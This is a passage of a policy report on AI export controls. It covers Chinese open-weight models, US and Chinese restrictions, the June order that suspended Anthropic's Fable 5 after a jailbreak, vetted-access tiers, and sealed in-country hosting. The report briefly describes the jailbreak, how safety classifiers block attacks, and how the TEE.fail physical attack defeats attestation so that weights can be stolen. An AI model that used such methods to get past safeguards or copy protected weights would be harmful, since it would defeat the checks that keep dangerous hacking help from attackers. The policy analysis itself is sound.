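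The White House went further towards what the industry wanted. Its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which officials described to companies on 4 August, leaves out open weights. Park, in the news site Forkast, says that open models are exempt from the 30-day federal review that closed models face. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The government doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check the government's reasons.

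As of early December, Washington doesn't appear to have banned Chinese open models or required anyone to label them. Its newest controls are on computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access", according to the think tank CNAS. The term generally refers to Chinese companies using advanced chips in other countries. Such a rule could slow the training of the next Kimi or Qwen models, but it can't affect the versions people have already downloaded.

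### What a ban would have to control

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. An American ban on Chinese models could apply at four points.

1. **The developer.** American law has little hold over a laboratory in Beijing. BIS put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025, which stops American companies from selling it controlled technology without a licence. Z.ai has published several models since then, including GLM-5.3.
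2. **The download site.** Hugging Face is an American company and would have to remove the files. People could still get them from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, or from one another.
3. **The host.** A few large American cloud companies run open models for many customers. They have offices, contracts and auditors, so the government could enforce a ban on them fairly easily.
4. **The product.** The government could forbid companies to sell products built on Chinese models, but it would have to recognise those models after people had altered them.

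Recognising an altered model is difficult. A website can block exact copies of a file by checking its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight slightly changes the hash completely, while the model behaves as before. An inspector who has both sets of weights can compare them and will often see that one was made from the other, but most companies that sell an AI product let outsiders see only its answers. This would also weaken a labelling rule like the one Ferrari proposes, because the government would mostly have to trust what sellers said.

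Banks, hospitals and government contractors would probably obey a ban, but criminals would not. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting a provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. For models that are already public, it seems only to determine who can use the capability easily. A ban could still be worthwhile to keep hidden flaws or political slant out of American government systems, since those users would comply, but it would do very little about hacking.

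A ban on publishing American weights would be easier to enforce, because American developers have to obey American law. But an export control normally requires the seller to know who the buyer is. Just Security points out that checking everyone who downloads a model would destroy open access, and that export controls wouldn't stop misuse by Americans. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, including chips and the moment before a developer publishes a model.

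Courts might also object to export controls on free speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

Export controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can use it, raised the same question. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so American companies sold foreigners web browsers with weaker encryption. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, and people abroad scanned it back into a computer. Some courts ruled that computer code was speech, and the government dropped most of the controls around 2000. It is harder to argue that weights are speech,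 because no human chooses the individual numbers.

The weaker encryption lasted longer than the controls. Much web software still supported it in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use it. This put Americans at risk along with everyone else. A country-based limit on AI models could similarly harm Americans if it left foreign hospitals and banks with worse tools for defending systems that Americans also depend on.

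### China's draft of 16 October 2026

China already has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies can't export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list, need a licence for those on the restricted list, and can export any others after registering the contract.

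In October, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 14 technologies to the list of prohibited exports and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40, 23 are in AI and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI that discovers software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It isn't clear whether these controls would cover only tools built for the purpose or also general models like GLM-5.3, which can look for flaws but also does ordinary programming. The ministries would also ban exports of models trained on sensitive state data and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

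The restricted list matters most for open weights. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes and translates the Chinese text, reports that a model would be on it if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is well over the size limit. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, is under it but could still be controlled because of its training compute or its ranking. Sunbird's work in Uganda would probably be unaffected. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so training the version with 32 billion weights took about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the threshold. That version also ranks far outside the world's top ten.

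The ranking condition is unusual because a model can stop meeting it. A Chinese laboratory could wait until ten better models had appeared and then publish without a licence, provided its model was also below the limits on size and training. At the present pace, the wait might be only months. The limits on size and training are fixed, so they would cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, unless the ministries raised them.

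The draft also treats the same model differently depending on how a foreign customer gets it.

| How the customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not controlled |
| Lightweight version on the customer's phone or laptop | Not controlled |
| Weights already published | Not controlled |
| New open release of a restricted model | Controlled, but can get an automatic licence |
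| The Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installation on other computers abroad | Controlled |

A health ministry that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model in its own building would therefore face more obstacles than one that sent its patients' questions to China through an API. This suits Chinese companies, which earn money from hosted access, and the Chinese government, which can oversee those companies. Most advocates of sovereignty want running a model locally to be the easier option.

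### What happens to future open releases

The exemption for published technology covers what is already public, but not new open releases of restricted models. The commerce ministry lists these releases among the cases that could get simpler treatment, "including automatic licensing" in the words of Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). If officials approve every application, Moonshot could publish a successor to K3 much as it publishes models today. But it would have to apply for a licence, and the government could stop granting licences automatically for one company or one model without passing a new law.

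The ministry says that the revision is routine, that it isn't aimed at any country, and that companies can still freely export the vast majority of AI technologies. It has also said that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, for instance by systems that write and alter malicious software without human help, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. Rivalry with the United States is probably the other main motive. The same report says that the talks officials held with AI companies in July about restricting foreigners' access also covered unreleased models.

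Xi Jinping also endorsed both openness and control in a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai that month. Tan (2026) reports in *China wants the world to use its AI* that he promised to promote Chinese open models and train thousands of AI practitioners across the developing world. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people quoted Xi's line about encouraging open source but paid less attention to his next point, about ensuring "security and controllability". Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

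The draft's three levels (prohibited, restricted and freely exportable) resemble the three tiers that the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed in May. The main difference is in the middle tier, which covers frontier models. Chen's security review would give officials a chance to stop a dangerous release, whereas the draft's automatic licence presumably involves little checking. Chen's version would do more for safety, but the ministries' version is better for a clinic waiting for the next Kimi.

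Observers disagree about how much has changed. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models. Catherine Thorbecke is calmer in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She thinks Beijing is keeping the supply open while making clear that it can cut it off, and that a cut-off would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry.

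One part already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated social media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration is not a licence, but the government learns from it what a laboratory intends to publish. That two companies completed it so quickly suggests officials were not trying to block releases.

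The public consultation closed on 15 November. As of early December, the ministries don't appear to have published a final catalogue, so the thresholds and the terms of automatic licences could still change.

### Building on models that two governments can restrict

Governments outside the United States and China already depend on open weights for many of their own models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of these projects are language models. Of the 40 whose developers disclose how they are building them, 17 start from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, and four do both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that another developer chose to publish, and in practice that developer is often Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open models uncritically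 only replaces one dependency with another, and the warning applies at least as much to Kenya or Indonesia.

The risk varies with the size of the model. The models that countries use for translation and routine health advice are far below China's thresholds, and neither government has proposed restricting them. A country that wants a top model for cyber defence faces more risk, because a top-ten ranking is enough to put a Chinese model on the restricted list. The best American models are closed, and the order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June showed that the US government could treat even hosted access as an export.

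A foreign government also has no formal role in the Chinese procedure. Moonshot would apply to the ministry, and a Kenyan agency that depended on Kimi could neither apply nor appeal. The American rule at least let governments negotiate for a larger chip quota, though India and Brazil had more to offer than Malawi did.

An American ban on Chinese models could hurt companies even in countries that ignored it. A Nairobi company that had built its product on Qwen might be unable to sell to American customers. If it rented its computing from an American cloud provider, it might have to switch to another. If Hugging Face removed the files, the company would also lose the simplest way to get modified versions of the model and share its own.

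Countries can prepare for most of this cheaply. A university can store K3 and other important open models on a few ordinary hard drives, even if it can't yet afford the processors to run the largest. Developers can keep their training data and local tests separate from any one model, as Sunbird did when it moved from Qwen to Gemma. These steps would not supply a successor to K3 if Beijing stopped issuing licences.

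## Hosted access for approved countries and users

A company can let people use its model without giving away the weights, and can allow trusted customers to do more with it than strangers. This is the main alternative to open release for models that are very good at hacking. But the company or its government can stop the service, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Identity checks, filters and closed accounts

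Providers stop some misuse by checking customers' identities and closing accounts, but they rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like part of an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. As a result, someone who slightly tricks the classifier will usually get only a harmless answer.

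Cautious filters also block honest security staff. Suppose a million people ask a model for security help and 100 of them are criminals. A classifier that catches 99% of the criminals and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else stops 99 criminals and almost 50,000 honest people. A looser filter would block fewer honest users but let more criminals through. If the provider can identify some of the honest users, it can relax the filter for them alone.

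In an example OpenAI gives for GPT-5.5, a defender asks the model to build a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular tool for making websites, to check that a repair works. The standard model refuses and suggests applying to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, whose members can get this kind of help.

Monitoring has drawbacks for customers too. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. A hospital whose government restricts sending patient records abroad may not be able to accept that. Customers can also lie about who they are, as Anthropic says Chinese companies did in order to distil Claude.

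### Who got the strongest hacking models

At first, Anthropic chose which defenders could use its Mythos Preview model, and most could not apply. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

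Ten days after the launch, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of the payment app Paytm were asking to test Mythos on their own systems. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The company didn't name the countries, but Business Today (2026) lists 14, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only developing country among them. It isn't clear whether any of the three payment companies received access.

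According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on any one of most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing 200 organisations by that measure is sensible if the aim is to protect the most people quickly. But an attack that hit everyone in Kenya would affect fewer than 60 million people. Small countries can therefore get access only through companies whose software is also used abroad.

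Countries outside the programme gain indirectly. When a partner fixes a security flaw in Linux, a clinic in Malawi that installs the update becomes safer. But nobody in the programme is likely to check software that only Malawi's government uses.

Few governments had access either. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists the United States government among the roughly 200 participants. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model early, and Free Press Journal reports that the June group included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. No report names a government body from a developing country.

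OpenAI took applications to join Trusted Access for Cyber, and Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government bodies went through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI gave early briefings on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to American agencies and to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Applications were also open to other countries. AlgeriaTech, a news site, advises Algerian banks and telecoms companies to apply, but expects most to need one to two years of preparation for the highest tier.

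Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A Kenyan bank that they turn down can buy ordinary security software or use an open model that is several months behind.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later, the US government sent the company an order.

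According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

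The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Government officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

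Anthropic didn't object to the government having such a power. It wanted a law with clear rules and a fair process, grounded in technical facts, and said this order met none of those conditions.

The Commerce Department used export controls to stop two AI models only ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The timing was awkward for the administration because, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences for developing or distributing AI models.

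The order didn't name Mythos Preview, and some of its earliest testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept using it. Techzine reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had only received an invitation to use the model, and that Anthropic then told the agency this could no longer go ahead. The more common account is that ENISA lost access it already had. Anthropic didn't explain how it decided who could keep access.

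The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European officials raised the matter with the White House, since Anthropic could no longer decide it alone. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, meanwhile discussed access for "trusted partners". No developing country belongs to the G7, so the countries with the least bargaining power had no vote on who might count as trusted.

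The interruption was a fairly mild test for a health ministry, because hardly anyone can have rebuilt a hospital's systems around Fable 5 in the three days it was available, and services using the older Claude Opus 4.8 kept running. A similar order a year later that covered every Claude model would have done far more damage.

### How users abroad regained access

American organisations were the first to regain access. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions that run or defend critical infrastructure were due to get it. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*, notes that the administration didn't publicly explain how it selected them.

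The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. By then Anthropic had revealed that the trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming for customers everywhere.

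Anthropic also promised the US government more:

- earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards before release
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for the government's own testing

No foreign government received similar promises, although its citizens use the same models.

Mythos 5 took much longer to reach anyone abroad. ENISA got it in early September, after months of negotiation, and only for defensive work. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute had the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had moved faster, and *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that it had already given ENISA both GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

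Europeans worried that Washington could use its control over access to AI models against them. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, disagrees. It suggests that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and used export control because they had no better legal tool. This is a plausible explanation for the order itself, since Americans lost Fable 5 too. It explains less well how access was restored, because once the government could choose whom to readmit to Mythos 5, it began with Americans.

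### The rules in December 2026

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its invitation list with a programme that security teams can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include the newest Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
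| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks or more |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and payment networks | Organisations | Up to 25 | No target |

The rules don't mention nationality or list approved countries. An individual needs a paid account, a passport or similar document, and sometimes a live photograph. An organisation needs its registration details and basic security, such as two-step login. In principle, this is a big improvement for a bank in Nairobi, which had no way to apply in April.

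The second tier is harder to reach. A company's own team has to show, for example, that it holds a recognised security certificate or has paid outsiders to report flaws for a year. A small testing firm needs at least two people with professional qualifications and evidence of recent work. For the third tier, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. A central bank in Africa that wants to test its payment network at this level would have to describe its plans to a foreign government.

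Many poorer countries need one skilled team to look after many weak institutions. The programme allows this but makes it awkward. A firm or national response team needs separate approval to use Claude for other organisations, and its customers can't question the model themselves. They can see only finished work that its staff have checked, which is probably what a district hospital with no technician wants anyway.

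Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules contain no provision for appealing to anyone outside the company.

The US government has published no general rule on when it would cut off a model again. Its November controls cover chips and servers, and the review of frontier models it described to companies in August is voluntary. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic wasn't the only company affected.

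The new identity checks could make another order worse for foreigners. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so American customers also lost Fable 5 and had reason to complain. A provider that holds everyone's passport or registration details could cut off only foreigners, who would then have less political support in Washington.

### What hosting adds to safety

The June episode also shows why developers want to keep the weights private. Less than three weeks after learning of a jailbreak, Anthropic had changed the service for every customer worldwide, which Z.ai couldn't do for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

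Hosting also lets a company sell one model in two forms. Anthropic offered a restricted form, Fable 5, to users such as teachers and programmers, and a less restricted form, Mythos 5, to vetted defenders. A developer can't do this with published weights, because any user can train away the restrictions. Without hosting, Anthropic would probably have had to withhold the model from the public, including people who wanted it for harmless uses such as help with Swahili lessons.

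The safeguards seem to work reasonably well. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and by the end of June nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's testers, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques often got past the safeguards of another model, GLM-5.3.

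Poorer countries share in this benefit. A ransomware gang that can't use Mythos 5 can't use it against a hospital in Malawi either.

The size of the benefit depends on what else the gang can use. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration of an attack. Cutting Kenyans off from Fable 5 for those tasks therefore protected nobody. Hosting protects people only while other available models lack the same skills, which in hacking has recently been about six months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

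### Running a closed model inside the country

A developer can also place its model in a data centre in the customer's country and keep the weights secret. The simplest way to do this is to use a local data centre owned by an American cloud company. Patients' records can then stay in Brazil or India, but the American company still runs the machines.

A stricter version uses processors that can encrypt what they are working on and prove which software they are running. Engineers call the proof attestation. It works roughly like this:

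1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the data centre. The file is useless without the key.
2. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its software and signs it with a secret that the chip maker built into the processor.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If somebody has changed the software to copy the weights, the hashes won't match.
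4. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only that processor can read.
5. The processor decrypts the weights in protected memory, where the data centre's own staff can't read them, and begins to answer questions.

A customer such as a ministry can use the same method to check that the machine is running software that doesn't send patients' records to the developer.

Google has sold a similar service since 2025, which lets customers run Gemini on machines in their own buildings. One version has no connection to outside networks. Google named Singaporean government agencies and Liquid C2, an African cloud company, among the first customers. Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere also install models on customers' machines. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer its strongest hacking model this way.

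They have good reason to hesitate, because whoever has the machine can physically open it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the secrets that protected Intel and AMD processors use to sign their reports. An attacker with those secrets could make an unprotected machine, including one with Nvidia's AI chips, look like a protected one, and the developer would send it the key.

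Stealing weights over the network is easier to prevent than stealing them from the server itself. A service that answers a thousand people at once, at 50 tokens a second each, sends out roughly 200 kilobytes a second. If the developer limits the connection to that speed, copying 1.4 terabytes, the compressed size of Kimi K3, would take 81 days, which should be long enough for somebody to notice. But a thief who physically opens the server can bypass this limit, so the developer has to trust the guards and the government that employs them.

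Moving the machine changes who can stop the service, but only some versions take that power away from the developer.

| Arrangement | Who has the machine | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's data centre abroad | Provider | Provider and its government |
| American cloud inside the country | Cloud company | Developer, cloud company, either government |
| Sealed machine that must renew its key online | Customer | Developer, its government, the customer's government |
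| Sealed machine with no outside connection | Customer | Customer and its government, until the licence or hardware expires |
| Downloaded open weights | Customer | Customer and its government |

A machine with no outside connection is the most dependable closed option, but the developer can't see how people use it. That may be acceptable for translation, though for a model like Mythos 5 it would remove most of the safety case for hosting.

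A developer could compromise by making each key last for a limited time. Suppose the machine renews its key every day and each key lasts 90 days. If the developer stops renewing, the hospital still has about three months to find another model, and its current model would have kept working through the June shutdown. This would give AI users something like a stockpile of pills. But a government that wanted to stop a dangerous use would also have to wait up to 90 days. The US government would probably not accept that delay for the strongest models, though it might for an older one.

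Access to chips is a further obstacle. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. The US government fears that traders would pass the chips on to China. Exporters don't need the licence if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, but they must report the sale. So Amazon can expand a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can build one. This favours American hosting over both sealed machines held by Brazilians and open models on Brazilian computers.

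### Promises between governments

A country could ask the United States to promise by treaty not to cut off its access to hosted models, but the precedent from nuclear power is discouraging. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and in 1978 Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear sites to inspection. American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s, and France took over the supply.

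Any such promise is difficult because the supplier may have a serious reason to break it, as the Americans did. Governments want to be able to stop supplying a dangerous technology when circumstances change, and trade agreements usually allow it. WTO rules, for instance, let members set aside their commitments to protect what they consider essential security interests. The June order would very likely have qualified, at least in the US government's view.

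A narrower promise might last longer. The United States could agree to give 90 days' notice before cutting off hospitals and other essential services, or to leave them an older model if it withdraws the newest. It left Claude Opus 4.8 available in June without any treaty, so promising to do the same again would be a small concession.

The European Commission and ENISA are drafting a plan for access to advanced models, and expect to have a secure platform for testing them by the end of 2026. The EU's huge market lets it bargain over the terms of access. India could perhaps do the same. Malawi would have to bargain jointly with its neighbours, as Latin American countries do when they buy vaccines together.

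### Several suppliers and a copy in reserve

A second supplier kept India's Tarapur nuclear plant running. A health ministry can also arrange a second supplier, but which one it chooses matters a lot. Suppose that each year an AI company has a 3% chance of dropping the ministry for its own reasons, and each government has a 2% chance of ordering all the AI companies in its country to do so.

| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in the same year |
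|---|---|
| One American company | 4.9% |
| Two American companies | 2.1% |
| One American and one Chinese company | 0.2% |

Adding a second American company as a supplier removes most of the commercial risk but none of the political risk. The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the two governments act independently. That assumption could fail in a serious conflict, when each government might demand that the ministry stop using models from the other's country. The ministry also has to test the second model regularly.

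The backup can be an open model instead of a hosted service. A ministry can store the model and arrange in advance to rent processors for it, which costs far less than running it all the time. That would be enough for routine health questions, though probably not for a bank's security team.

Another possibility is escrow. Businesses that depend on a small software company often make it deposit its code with a third party, which releases the code if the company goes bankrupt. An AI developer could deposit its weights in the same way, so that customers would keep access if it failed or retired the model. The third party would need enough computers to run the service itself, because a ministry without processors could do little with the weights.

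Escrow protects customers less well against a government order. A third party in California would have to obey the same order as Anthropic. One in Switzerland might not, but the developer would first have to send the weights there, and the US government could require a licence for that. Keeping another copy in Switzerland would also increase the risk of theft. An international body would face the same problems, much as the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan still depends on its members' cooperation.

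These objections are strongest for the newest models. As with a compulsory transfer, the objections matter much less once open models have caught up with them, and the US government would then have little reason to refuse a licence.
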